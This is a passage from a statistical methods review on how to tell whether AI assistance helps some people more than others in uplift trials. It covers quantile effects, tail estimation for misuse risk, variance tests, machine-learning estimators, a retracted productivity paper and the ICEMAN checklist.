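Without rank invariance, researchers can still work out which distributions of gains are possible. Fan and Park give limits on the share of people whose gain is at most δ. If F₁(y) and F₀(y) are the shares of the AI and control arms that score y or less, then

Lowest possible share = the largest value of F₁(y) − F₀(y − δ), or 0 if that is negative

Highest possible share = 1 + the smallest value of F₁(y) − F₀(y − δ), or 1 if that is positive

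Researchers calculate the difference at every score y and use the most extreme values to set the limits, which are usually wide. The next table assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same SD in both arms and that AI raises the average by 0.5 SD.

| Quantity | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who gained | 20% | 100% |
| Share who gained more than 1 SD | 0% | 80% |
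| Median individual gain | −0.85 SD | 1.85 SD |

These limits would apply even with unlimited participants, and a real trial adds sampling error. *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997) found such limits not very informative in practice. An earlier version, *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (Clements, Heckman and Smith, 1994), used data on women's earnings and employment and could produce plausible distributions of gains only by assuming that people who do well under one condition also tend to do well under the other. Rank invariance is the extreme form of that assumption. Fan and Park show that using baseline characteristics generally narrows the limits, because people can then swap places only with others who share those characteristics.

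*Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) presents a newer method that relies only on the random assignment and can test statements such as "more than 10 of these 150 people gained from AI". The test starts by assuming that at most 10 people gained. In the case most favorable to that assumption, those 10 were the highest scorers in the AI arm and their gains were unlimited, so the test moves them to the bottom of the ranking. If the AI arm still ranks higher than chance would explain, we can conclude that more than 10 people gained.

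The method requires no assumptions about ranks, but it often supports only a weak conclusion. With 75 people per arm and an average gain of one SD, an ordinary rank-sum test of this kind would typically show only that about 14 of the 150 gained. Other rank statistics can do better, depending on how the gains are distributed. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) develops tests that combine several of them.

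### A welfare experiment with 4,803 cases

*What Mean Impacts Miss* (Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes, 2006) is the model for using QTEs. It analysed a Connecticut experiment that randomly assigned 4,803 welfare cases, almost all headed by women, to the existing programme or to a new one called Jobs First. Women on Jobs First could keep their full benefits while earning up to the poverty line, but most could receive them for only 21 months.

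Economic theory predicted that the new rules would have no effect on the earnings of women who would not work under either programme, would encourage others to start work, and would lead some higher earners to work less so that they could qualify for benefits. An average would combine all three responses.

During the first seven quarters, average quarterly earnings rose by a statistically insignificant $82. The QTEs followed the predicted pattern. They were zero at almost all ranks below the median, because about half of the quarterly earnings in each group were zero. They were positive from the 49th to the 82nd percentile and negative from the 88th to the 97th. The negative effects were uncertain, and only the one at the 92nd percentile was individually significant at the paper's 10% level.

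The average was even less informative about total income after the time limit began to apply. Average total income rose by only $14 a quarter, but QTEs ranged from about −$300 in the lower half of the distribution to about $300 in the upper half. Bitler and colleagues concluded that the programme reduced some women's incomes and raised others', a conclusion that does not require rank invariance. They did not claim to know which women lost income. If changes in rank kept the number of women who lost income small, those women must have lost more.

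The analysis also found that QTEs varied far more within the usual subgroups, such as women with and without a high school diploma, than average effects varied between them, which suggests that subgroup averages are not an adequate substitute for QTEs. In a follow-up paper, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes simulated earnings under the assumption that the effect was the same for everyone within a subgroup, and the simulation reproduced the actual QTEs poorly.

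Even with 33,621 quarterly records for the first period, Bitler and colleagues left the 98th and 99th percentiles out of their graphs because the estimates varied too much from sample to sample. They also had a theory that predicted the shape of the results. An AI trial with 150 people and no such prediction could produce a similar-looking curve by chance.

### Why the tail matters for misuse

An employer usually cares about average output, but a developer assessing misuse needs to know how many people could complete a dangerous task. If the task is very hard, this number depends almost entirely on the upper tail, and a small change in the distribution of performance can change it substantially.

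The table shows the share of people who perform above a high level, measured in SDs above the average without AI. Scores are assumed to follow a bell curve. In the third column, AI adds 0.5 SD to everyone's score. In the fourth, AI leaves the average unchanged but makes the scores 20% more spread out.

| Level required | Without AI | Everyone gains 0.5 SD | Same average, 20% more spread |
|---|---|---|---|
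| 2 SD | 2.3% | 6.7% (2.9 times) | 4.8% (2.1 times) |
| 3 SD | 0.135% | 0.62% (4.6 times) | 0.62% (4.6 times) |
| 4 SD | 0.003% | 0.023% (7 times) | 0.043% (14 times) |

A trial that compared only average scores would find no uplift in the last column, even though the number of people above 4 SD had risen fourteenfold. The proportional increase is also larger for harder tasks. But these figures hold only if scores follow the same bell curve far beyond the best scores in any small trial, which cannot be tested in such a trial.

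### How few top performers a small trial contains

For a large enough sample, the standard error of a sample quantile is approximately

SE = √(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f

Here n is the number of people in the arm and f is the height of the score distribution at that quantile. Scores are sparse in the tail, so f is small and the standard error is large. The next table gives results for 75 people per arm and normally distributed scores.

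| Comparison between arms | People above that rank in each arm | Standard error | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | – | 0.16 SD | 0.46 SD |
| Median | 37 or 38 | 0.20 SD | 0.57 SD |
| 75th percentile | About 19 | 0.22 SD | 0.62 SD |
| 90th percentile | 7 or 8 | 0.28 SD | 0.78 SD |
| 95th percentile | About 4 | 0.35 SD | 0.97 SD |

Estimating the effect at the 95th percentile as precisely as the average effect would take about 4.5 times as many people.

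A claim that AI helps most at the top also needs a comparison between two quantile treatment effects (QTEs), for the same reason that a subgroup claim needs an interaction test. The difference between the QTEs at the 95th percentile and the median has a standard error of 0.36 SD, so the trial has 80% power only if the effect at the 95th percentile is about 1 SD larger than the effect at the median. A graph of QTEs that rises towards the right may therefore reflect the scores of three or four people.

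With so few people in the tail, even the standard error is unreliable, because its formula treats the estimate as normally distributed. An interval based only on the order of the scores avoids this assumption. In an arm of 75 people, a 95% interval for the 95th percentile runs from the ninth-highest score to the highest. For the 99th percentile, there is a 47% chance that nobody in the arm scores above the true value, so the highest score can't serve as an upper limit. The arm would need about 370 people for the highest score to serve as one.

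Extremal quantile inference methods address this problem by replacing the normal approximation with one from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest of many observations behave. Researchers use the highest scores to estimate how quickly the tail thins out, then use that rate to calculate intervals for extreme quantiles or to extend the curve beyond the data. These methods help when a large trial has dozens of observations in the tail, but are little help with only four, because the estimated rate would depend heavily on each one.

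The top performers in a novice sample also can't represent experts, who have years of training. The 95th percentile of 75 novices is the score of an unusually successful novice, who may have been lucky. A random sample of the public would be little better. If a country of 100 million people has 50,000 specialists, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 150 people has about a 7% chance of including at least one.

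### Counting people above a fixed level

Another way to study the tail is to choose a score in advance and compare the share of each arm that reaches it. If F₁ and F₀ are plotted on the same graph, a QTE is the horizontal distance between the curves at a given rank, and the difference in shares is the vertical distance at a given score. The difference in shares is often more useful for studying misuse, because the question is how many people could perform at a particular level. Interpreting it as a change in how many people could do so doesn't require rank invariance.

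The level should correspond to a real outcome, such as producing a working result. In the Active Site trial, only about 6% of participants succeeded at all three core tasks, a tail outcome of this kind.

Counting the people who reach a high level of performance reveals little about AI's effect on the upper tail when few people reach that level. Suppose 5% reach it without AI. With 75 people per arm, AI would have to raise the share to about 20% for the trial to have 80% power. That is equivalent to adding 0.8 SD to everyone's score, whereas a comparison of average scores could detect a gain of 0.46 SD with the same power. Researchers should therefore report the full distribution of scores as well as the count.

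### Comparing the spread of scores

If AI adds the same amount to everyone's score, the two arms should have the same variance, apart from chance. A different variance in the AI arm is therefore evidence that gains differ on the scale used. The relationship is

Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(gain) + 2 × Cov(Y(0), gain)

The last term measures whether people who do better without AI gain more or less from it. If stronger people gain more, scores in the AI arm are more spread out. If weaker people gain more, the covariance is negative and can cancel the variation in gains. In the four-person example, this happens when only person A gains. The gains have a variance of 3, and the covariance of −1.5 counts twice, so the variance of the scores stays at 1.25. Equal variances therefore don't prove that everyone gained equally.

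The difference between the two arms' SDs also gives a minimum for the SD of individual gains. If scores have an SD of 10 points without AI and 13 with it, the gains have an SD of at least 3 points. Fan and Park describe a related test by Heckman and colleagues of whether the smallest variance of gains that fits the data is greater than zero.

With 75 people per arm and normally distributed scores, an observed variance ratio of 1 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.63 to 1.58, so the AI arm's SD could be anywhere from 20% smaller to 26% larger than the control arm's. A trial this size has 80% power only if AI increases the SD by at least about 38% or reduces it by at least about 28%. The 20% increase in SD in the earlier table, which raised the number of people above 4 SD fourteenfold, would be significant in only about one trial in three.

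The usual F test for comparing variances works only if scores follow a bell curve. If they follow a skewed exponential distribution, as completion times sometimes do, the test would give a false positive in roughly a third of large trials even if AI changed every score by the same amount. A ceiling on scores can also reduce the variance in the AI arm.

Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, developed a test that doesn't assume a bell curve. It works as follows:

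1. Subtract the average gain from every score in the AI arm, then measure the largest vertical distance between the two arms' cumulative curves. If everyone gained equally, the curves should be close together.
2. Assume that AI adds exactly the same amount, c, to everyone. This makes it possible to fill in the score each person would have had in the other arm.
3. Reassign people to the arms at random on a computer, many times, and calculate the distance each time.
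4. The p-value is the share of these reassignments that produce a distance at least as large as the real one.
5. Nobody knows the true c, so repeat the procedure for every value in a 99.9% confidence interval for the average gain. Take the largest p-value and add 0.001.

The last step can change the p-value. In one simulated data set, the p-value was 0.16 with the true average gain, 0.09 with the estimated gain in its place, and 0.17 with the full procedure. A simpler test that ignored the uncertainty about c gave false positives in 36% to 45% of simulations with highly skewed scores.

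This protection results in low statistical power. In the next table, AI raises scores by an average of 1 SD, scores without AI follow a bell curve, and people who score higher without AI gain more from it.

| Participants in total | SD of gains: 0.2 | SD of gains: 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5% | 23.1% |
| 400 | 24.8% | 93.0% |
| 800 | 52.3% | 100% |

With 100 participants and gains that have an SD of 0.5, the F test would have about 80% power, but only because the simulated scores are normally distributed. Ding and colleagues' procedure also works with the variance ratio or any other statistic in place of the distance between curves, so researchers who expect AI to change the spread can choose a statistic suited to detecting that change.

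The procedure can also test whether known subgroups account for all the variation. Ding and colleagues applied it to vocabulary scores from a trial of Head Start, an American preschool programme, with 3,586 children. A test of whether the effect was the same for every child gave p = 0.033. A second test, which allowed the effect to differ by age, language background and earlier academic skills and adjusted for other characteristics, gave p = 0.003. Gains therefore varied beyond those subgroups, but the test could not identify why. A change of scale could remove such variation if the cumulative score distributions of the treatment and control groups never cross.

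### The paper claiming that top scientists gained most

For several months, the most striking evidence that AI favours top performers came from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), a paper by a doctoral student at MIT. It claimed that a large American company had introduced an AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 scientists in three waves, with teams randomly assigned to each wave. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, with the top tenth increasing their output by 81% and the bottom third gaining little.

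Toner-Rodgers presented these as effects at different points of "the productivity distribution", but they were subgroup effects, not QTEs. He described grouping scientists by their discoveries before the tool arrived and estimating a separate effect for each group. This design doesn't need rank invariance and is the right one for asking whether the most able people gain most. He also suggested a plausible mechanism, that top scientists used their expertise to pick out the AI's promising suggestions while others wasted time testing bad ones.

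The claim spread widely. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025) repeated the 81% figure and the explanation. According to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* also covered the paper, and the economist Daron Acemoglu had called it "fantastic".

On 16 May 2025, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) announced that, after an internal review, the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn and said the author was no longer at the university. It did not publish the review's details, citing student privacy laws. Acemoglu and David Autor, another MIT economist thanked in the paper, had raised concerns with the university. They said nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public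 discussions.

*A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the results were suspiciously clean, with a clear and significant effect on nearly every measure of success. Real data are seldom this clean. If ten independent tests each had 80% power, all ten would be significant only about 11% of the time. Tests on the same scientists are not independent, though, so clean results are a reason to ask for the data, not proof that something is wrong.

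The design Toner-Rodgers described would have passed most of the statistical checks that apply to subgroup claims, because it had random assignment, a pre-treatment measure of skill, and far more participants than most AI trials. These strengths don't help if the data are unreliable, so the paper should count as no evidence about who gains from AI. It is not among the three studies favouring stronger performers in Benzell and Myers's list, so excluding it does not change their count.

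## Machine-learning estimates of who benefits

Machine-learning methods are meant to show who gains most without researchers having to choose which groups to compare, as they do for subgroup comparisons. The methods use many baseline characteristics at once, such as age, education, test scores and practice with chatbots, to estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) for each combination of them. Quantile treatment effects can show that gains vary, but not who gains most.

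In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025) report that 76 of 189 randomised trials published in top economics journals since 2006 (40%) included at least one subgroup analysis. They argue that looking only at preregistered subgroups wastes data, because researchers now measure many characteristics and often have little idea which ones matter. But a flexible method can search far more combinations of characteristics than a person could, and a small trial contains little information about each combination.

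### Two models and a subtraction

The simplest method, known as the T-learner, fits one model to the scores in the AI arm and another to the scores in the control arm. A person's predicted gain is the difference between the two predictions:

Predicted gain = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

When separate models predict scores from baseline characteristics in each arm, each model fits some of the chance variation in its own arm, and subtracting one prediction from the other combines their errors. Suppose AI adds the same amount to everyone's score, each arm has 75 people, and the researchers fit an ordinary regression with ten characteristics unrelated to performance. The true coefficients are all zero, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.13 standard deviations (SD), and the difference between the arms' coefficients has a standard error of about 0.18 SD. Over ten characteristics, these errors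 produce predicted gains that vary across people with an SD of about 0.56, even though everyone's true gain is the same.

The table shows the apparent difference in gains between the fifth of people predicted to gain the most and the fifth predicted to gain the least. The true difference is zero in every cell.

| Participants | 5 characteristics | 10 characteristics | 20 characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
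| 150 | 1.1 SD | 1.6 SD | 2.4 SD |
| 1,000 | 0.4 SD | 0.6 SD | 0.8 SD |
| 5,000 | 0.2 SD | 0.3 SD | 0.4 SD |

Methods that drop weak predictors reduce this noise but can create a false difference in another way. Suppose experience adds 10 points to scores in both arms. If the model for the AI arm keeps experience and the model for the control arm happens to drop it, the subtraction will make experienced people appear to gain 10 points more from AI.

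An S-learner fits a single model to everyone's data and treats access to AI as one more characteristic. It then predicts each person's score with and without access. If the model picks up only strong patterns, it will tend to predict similar gains for everyone, so it is more likely to miss a real difference than to produce a false one.

### What the R-learner and X-learner correct

The R-learner removes differences in general performance before it looks for differences in gain. It first predicts each person's score, m(x), from baseline characteristics without using the arm. When half the participants have AI, it then looks for the gain function τ(x) that minimises

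Σ [ (Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) − (Aᵢ − ½) × τ(xᵢ) ]²

Aᵢ is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm. On average, a person with AI should score half her gain from AI above m(x), and a similar person without it should score the same amount below. m(x) already includes the benefit of experience that both arms share, so that benefit isn't estimated by two separate models whose estimates could differ.

The X-learner is designed for arms of very different sizes. If 1,000 people work without AI and 50 work with it, researchers can fit a detailed model to the control arm but only a crude one to the AI arm. The X-learner uses the control model to estimate what each of the 50 would have scored without AI, subtracts that estimate from the person's actual score, and fits a model to the resulting gains. It also uses the AI-arm model to estimate what each person in the control arm would have gained from AI, and fits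 a second model to those gains, but gives it less weight. Most uplift trials have arms of similar size, so the X-learner helps them less.

Another approach gives each person a stand-in for her unknown gain. In a trial with equal arms, the formula that Bornkamp and colleagues use to screen subgroups becomes

AI arm: φ = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + 2 × (Y − μ₁(x))

Control arm: φ = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) − 2 × (Y − μ₀(x))

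If the models predict a score of 6 with AI and 5 without it, someone who scores 8 with AI has φ = 1 + 4 = 5, and someone who scores 4 without AI has φ = 1 + 2 = 3. The average of φ in any group defined at baseline estimates that group's gain, although one person's φ is not that person's real gain. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are poor, provided each person's predictions come from models fitted to other people's data.

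### Causal forests

A causal forest searches directly for characteristics that separate people with larger gains from people with smaller ones. Athey and Imbens (2016) developed the causal tree, and Wager and Athey (2018) combined many trees into a forest. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of participants and divide it into two parts.
2. In the first part, try different characteristics and cutoffs, and choose the division that produces the largest difference in gain between the two resulting groups. Divide each group again in the same way, stopping before any group has too few people from either arm.
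3. Sort the people in the second part into the same groups, and estimate each group's gain by comparing its AI and control participants.
4. Repeat this with thousands of subsamples, and average the estimates for each combination of characteristics.

*The High-benefit Approach* gives an example of a simplified medical tree in which the treatment reduces adverse events by 3 percentage points among women over 65 but may increase them by 2 points among men with systolic blood pressure below 140.

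Using different people for steps 2 and 3 is called honesty. Suppose researchers split 75 people at the median on each of ten unrelated characteristics, and AI helps everyone equally. The largest of the ten apparent differences in gain would average about 0.87 SD, but the same difference measured in new people would average zero.

A single tree changes its estimate abruptly at each cutoff, so someone with 24 months of experience might have a very different predicted gain from someone with 25. Averaging trees from different subsamples smooths out these jumps because the trees have different cutoffs. Wager and Athey also derived confidence intervals from how a person's estimate changes with which participants are in each subsample. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the theory behind these intervals covers only trials with very few baseline characteristics, so it does not apply to many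 real trials.

An honest tree uses some people to form its groups and others to estimate their gains, which leaves few people for each step in a small trial. With 150 participants and subsamples of 75, each tree has only 37 or 38 people for estimating gains. If every final group needs at least five people from each arm, a tree can have no more than three groups. Even a group that the tree identifies correctly may differ from the others in several ways. Rigdon, Baiocchi and Basu, in *Preventing false discovery of heterogeneous treatment effect subgroups in randomized trials*, warn that such imbalances between candidate subgroups can lead to false detections, and they propose a tree method that first matches people on their other characteristics.

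### Testing whether the predictions hold

Estimating the whole CATE function is very hard because the data required grows quickly with the number of characteristics. Halving the error in an average effect takes four times as many people. For a smooth CATE function (one with two bounded derivatives), a worst-case result cited by Chernozhukov and colleagues implies that halving the error takes about six times as many people if the function depends on one characteristic and 128 times as many if it depends on ten.

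They therefore aim for something easier. They use one part of the data to train any machine-learning method they like, which gives each person a predicted gain S and a predicted score without AI, B. They treat S as a possibly poor guess and use the rest of the data to test it. With half the participants in each arm, the regression is

Y = α₀ + α₁B + α₂S + β₁(A − ½) + β₂(A − ½)(S − S̄) + error

S̄ is the average predicted gain. β₁ is the average gain from AI, and β₂ shows how closely real gains follow predicted ones:

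β₂ = Cov(true CATE, S) / Var(S)

A slope of 1 means that people whose predicted gains differ by 10 points have actual gains that differ by 10 points on average. With a slope of 0.3, the actual difference is 3 points, so the predictions contain some information but overstate the differences. Multiplying the predicted differences by the slope gives the best linear predictor of the CATE. A slope of zero could mean either that AI helps everyone equally or that the method failed to find the people AI helps most.

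Chernozhukov and colleagues show why this test is necessary by simulating 1,000 observations, half for training and half for testing. The treatment had no effect on anyone, but a random forest still predicted effects that varied from person to person. The test showed no significant evidence of any effect. Replacing the raw predictions with the best linear predictor reduced the error by 68%, compared with 5% in a second example where effects varied strongly.

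### Sorted groups and rankings

Researchers can also sort the people in the held-out data by predicted gain, divide them into fifths, and compare the two arms within each fifth to estimate the sorted group average treatment effects. If the predictions are useful, the real gain should be larger in the top fifth than in the bottom one.

A classification analysis then compares the average characteristics of the top and bottom fifths. It might show that 70% of the top fifth and 30% of the bottom fifth are novices. As with any effect modifier, such a difference doesn't show that being a novice causes the larger gain.

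Yadlowsky and colleagues proposed the rank-weighted average treatment effect, which doesn't require researchers to choose a number of groups. It measures how much more people gain than average when those with the highest predicted gains get AI first. In this example, the five groups, ordered from highest to lowest predicted gain, actually gain 20, 14, 8, 6 and 2 points.

| Share given AI, highest predicted gains first | Their average gain | Difference from the overall average |
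|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 10 |
| 40% | 17 | 7 |
| 60% | 14 | 4 |
| 80% | 12 | 2 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

The last column averages 4.6 points. The full method uses every possible share instead of five, and researchers can choose each share's weight. Equal weights suit a question about a few people with very large gains, as in misuse research, while weights that increase with the share suit an employer who plans to give AI to most of the staff. If the ranking contains no information about gains, the measure is zero.

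### A trial with 150 participants

If a trial has 150 participants and uses half of them for training, 75 remain for testing. Splitting those 75 into fifths puts 15 people in each group, with seven or eight in each arm, so each group's estimated gain has a standard error of about 0.5 SD. Using fewer groups reduces the standard error, but not enough to make the estimates precise.

| Number of groups | People in each | Standard error of a group's gain | Smallest difference between top and bottom detectable with 80% power |
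|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 or 38 | 0.33 SD | 1.3 SD |
| 3 | 25 | 0.40 SD | 1.6 SD |
| 5 | 15 | 0.52 SD | 2.0 SD |

A 150-person trial could find a difference between fifths only if one group gained 2 SD more than another. The average gain in the Argentine trial by Cruces and colleagues was about 1 SD, which is already very large. The slope test is more powerful because it uses everyone's predicted gain, but actual gains would still have to rise by about 0.65 SD for each SD of predicted gain.

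Larger trials also lose power when researchers don't name the characteristic in advance. If the 0.41 SD difference between education groups in the Argentine trial is the true one and the groups are equal in size, a preregistered test on all 1,174 participants has about 94% power. If a machine-learning method instead trained on half the participants and correctly picked out education as the only characteristic that matters, a test on the other half would have only about 70% power. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to specify in advance any difference they consider important.

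### Different splits, different answers

The results also depend on which participants are in the training half. Suppose researchers measure ten unrelated characteristics and only one of them, experience, affects the gain, with novices gaining 0.5 SD more. In a training half of 75 people, experience would show the largest difference in gain only about a quarter of the time. In most splits, the classification analysis could therefore point to an irrelevant characteristic, and two teams with the same data could publish different conclusions about who benefits.

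Using a single split also gives researchers room to choose. In an earlier version of the paper, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2017) warned that they may unintentionally look for a "good" split that supports what they already believe. Fixing the split in advance prevents this, but that split may turn out to be unusual. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend using many random splits and reporting the median estimate, the median p-value and the medians of the interval limits. In small trials, they also suggest using only splits that keep the planned balance between arms. Even then, in the 150-person trial, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one fifth has four or fewer people from one of the arms.

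The earlier version doubled the median p-value to allow for the splitting. The 2025 version doesn't recommend this, because the undoubled p-value was already conservative in the researchers' numerical experiments. Either way, taking the median makes the result less dependent on a lucky split, but it can't add information beyond what the trial has. Bi and colleagues note that groups may reappear consistently even when the statistical claims about them aren't valid.

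### Performance in simulated trials

Miratrix, Polskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials*, tested 18 methods on simulated trials based on data from two American education programmes. They fitted nine different models to the real data and treated each model's pattern of gains as the truth in a separate set of simulations. In most of the simulations, gains had a standard deviation of 0.2 for continuous outcomes.

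The table shows how often each method's predictions were more accurate than predicting the average effect for everyone, across all sample sizes. It also shows the correlation between the predicted and true rankings of gains. BART (Bayesian additive regression trees) adds up the predictions of many small trees and limits the influence of each one. The lasso is a regression that drops weak predictors.

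| Method | More accurate than the average effect | Rank correlation, 1,000 people | 2,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, one model (S-learner) | 97% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Causal forest | 95% | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| R-learner with lasso | 86% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Random forests, one per arm (T-learner) | 42% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| BART, one model per arm (T-learner) | 28% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
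| Regression with AI interactions | 37% | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The two T-learners ranked people almost as well as the causal forest, but their predicted gains were usually further from the truth than the plain average was. This fits the arithmetic above, since subtracting one noisy model's predictions from another's exaggerates how much gains vary. T-learners are therefore a poor choice for estimating how much more one person gains than another, even when their rankings look reasonable.

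No method predicted individuals' gains accurately enough to rely on. Miratrix and colleagues estimate that with a rank correlation of 0.5, about 55–65% of the people predicted to be in the top fifth of gains belong there. They consider this useful for exploring patterns but possibly not sufficient for high-stakes decisions about individuals. The simulations assumed that the measured characteristics explained all the variation in gains, which is the most favourable case. Adding irrelevant characteristics reduced the best method's rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.50.

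The smallest simulated trial had 1,000 people, about nine times the median size of the studies Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had worked on. *Evaluation of Supervised Learning Approaches for Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effect* notes that researchers often use these methods on smaller samples than the original papers tested, so it is unclear whether the intervals and p-values are valid.

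The simulation results also suggest roughly how large a trial needs to be. If real gains have an SD of 0.2 and a rank correlation of 0.55 with predicted gains, they would rise by about 0.11 SD for each SD of predicted gain. Detecting this slope with 80% power would take about 2,600 people, in addition to the 2,000 used to train the model. The total of about 4,600 is close to the 4,867 developers in Cui and colleagues' three combined experiments.

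Simulations of medical trials have used smaller samples but favourable conditions. Sun, Sechidis and colleagues (2022) designed a reusable set of test cases in *Comparing algorithms for characterizing treatment effect heterogeneity in randomized trials*. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) adapts these cases for trials of 500 people. It reports that Sun and colleagues gave the overall comparison 50% power and, in one setting, the interaction test 80%. Most real trials have much less power to detect an interaction than to detect the average gain.

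*Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) illustrates how irrelevant characteristics can hide a real difference in treatment effects. In its simulation, one of 30 characteristics changed the treatment's effect, but an overall test for varying effects gave p = 0.17 with 500 patients. The p-value was substantially lower with 1,000 patients, and with 500 patients when the analysis used only the two characteristics that mattered for the outcome or the effect. This single illustration doesn't show how often the test would miss a real difference. However, *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) also warns that machine-learning algorithms may fail to find real differences when there are many characteristics and few people.

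### Checking learned differences on other people

The best test of a learned difference in benefit is whether it predicts gains among people whose data the method did not use. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe work by Davis and Heller, who used a causal forest to predict which young people would benefit most from a summer jobs programme and then checked the predictions in a held-out sample. This check protects against overfitting, but the held-out people come from the same trial, so it can't show whether the pattern would hold with a different AI system, task or group of participants.

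Miratrix and colleagues' analysis of a real trial shows why researchers also need to look at what the method has learned. They applied BART to data from 1,254 students in a trial of Career Academies, a high school programme. The programme raised men's later earnings by $230 a month and women's by $73. Men made up 79% of the fifth of students with the highest predicted gains and 18% of the fifth with the lowest. Several other machine-learning methods also predicted larger gains for men.

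This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the methods used the same data. If men in the programme did well by luck, every method would show the same pattern. An earlier analysis of the trial had already reported that the earnings gains were concentrated among men, so this finding was not new. Missing data separated the groups even more sharply than gender did. Baseline reading scores were missing for 91% of students in the bottom fifth but only 5% in the top fifth. A missing score might indicate something real about a student or school, or it might reflect how the researchers collected the data. An AI trial could have the same problem if some participants skipped the baseline questionnaire.

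Human judgement offers a simpler comparison. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite research by Hussam, Rigol and Roth in which villagers outperformed machine-learning tools at predicting who would get the highest returns from extra capital. Before an AI trial, researchers could ask supervisors or teachers who they expect to gain most and record the answers. These predictions would use none of the trial's data, so researchers could test them on all the participants.

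### When the methods are worth using

Defenders of these methods suggest screening as one use, where researchers look for a difference worth testing in another trial. They don't claim that a small trial can establish who benefits. Bornkamp and colleagues treat their p-values as a measure of how surprising the data would be if the treatment affected everyone equally, not as a yes-or-no test, and intend the results as a starting point for discussion. Using the methods this way is reasonable if researchers report how many characteristics they searched and treat the result as a hypothesis.

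Researchers can also use these estimates to check whether a planned analysis has missed a large difference. *Effect of Physician Gender and Race on Simulated Patients' Ratings and Confidence* reports a trial that used BART to check whether some kinds of people reacted differently to a doctor's gender or race. In two samples, the estimated effects were similar across participants, and no participant's 95% interval excluded zero.

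This kind of result is more reassuring in a larger trial. With 5,000 participants, half of them held out, the 95% interval for the difference in gain between the top and bottom fifths would extend about 0.25 SD either side of the estimate. With 150 participants, it would extend about 1.4 SD either side, so a very large difference could go unnoticed. Even a narrow interval applies only to differences that the method could predict from the measured characteristics. Tests that compare the spread or shape of scores in the two arms don't need those characteristics, but Nestler and Salditt (2024), in *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests*, found that all the tests they studied had low power in small and moderate samples.

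The case for machine learning is strongest when the data set is very large and a decision depends on where a programme works best. Chernozhukov and colleagues developed their methods partly for an immunisation experiment in the Indian state of Haryana, with 2,360 villages and records on 295,038 children. The most effective combination of incentives, reminders and local ambassadors increased monthly measles vaccinations by 44% but was expensive, so the government wanted to use it only where it would help most. The researchers had data on many village characteristics but no specific theory about which ones mattered. Researchers studying AI assistance may be just as uncertain about who gains, but to get enough data they would usually have to pool several trials that measured the same baseline characteristics.

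## Criteria for judging a claimed difference

A claim that AI helps one group more than another can fail because of chance, low power, the choice of scale or errors in sorting people into groups. Readers who rely on memory will probably overlook something, so medical researchers have listed the main checks. One of the most carefully developed lists is ICEMAN, the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses. Its users answer five questions about a randomised trial, then rate the credibility of the claimed difference from very low to high.

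### From early checklists to ICEMAN

Yusuf, Wittes and colleagues (1991) separated "proper" subgroups, defined by characteristics measured at baseline, from "improper" ones, defined by characteristics the treatment may have affected. *A Consumer's Guide to Subgroup Analyses* (Oxman and Guyatt, 1992) lists questions for readers, including whether the hypothesis came before the analysis, whether it was one of only a few tested, and whether other studies found the same difference.

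Since then, 30 groups have proposed lists of 3 to 21 criteria. Schandelmaier and colleagues found that none had developed its list rigorously or tried it on users before publishing it. To build ICEMAN, they collected 36 candidate criteria from 150 publications and asked a panel of experts to rate the importance of each. They then gave drafts to 17 review authors, trial researchers and journal editors, who each applied the tool to a published claim.

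ICEMAN's developers designed it to assess claims that a difference exists, and noted that claims of no difference would need other criteria. A good ICEMAN score therefore can't support a claim such as "experience makes no difference to what people gain from AI".

### The five questions

Each ICEMAN form covers one outcome, one effect measure and one effect modifier. Researchers should normally have measured the modifier before randomisation. In the tool's manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) show why, using a trial of intensive insulin treatment. Among patients who spent less than three days in intensive care, mortality was higher with the treatment than in the control group. Among those who stayed longer, it was lower. But the treatment shortened stays, so control patients had to be healthier to leave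 within three days, and this probably created the difference. A claim that heavy users of AI gain more would fail the same criterion, because use is measured after randomisation.

The questions have four possible answers each.

| Question | Definitely reduces credibility | Probably reduces it, or unclear | Probably increases it | Definitely increases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did researchers predict the direction? | No, or they predicted the opposite | Vague prediction, or no direction | Yes, but no protocol is available | Yes, in an earlier protocol |
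| Does earlier evidence agree? | It points the other way | Little or no support | Limited or indirect support | Strong, directly applicable support |
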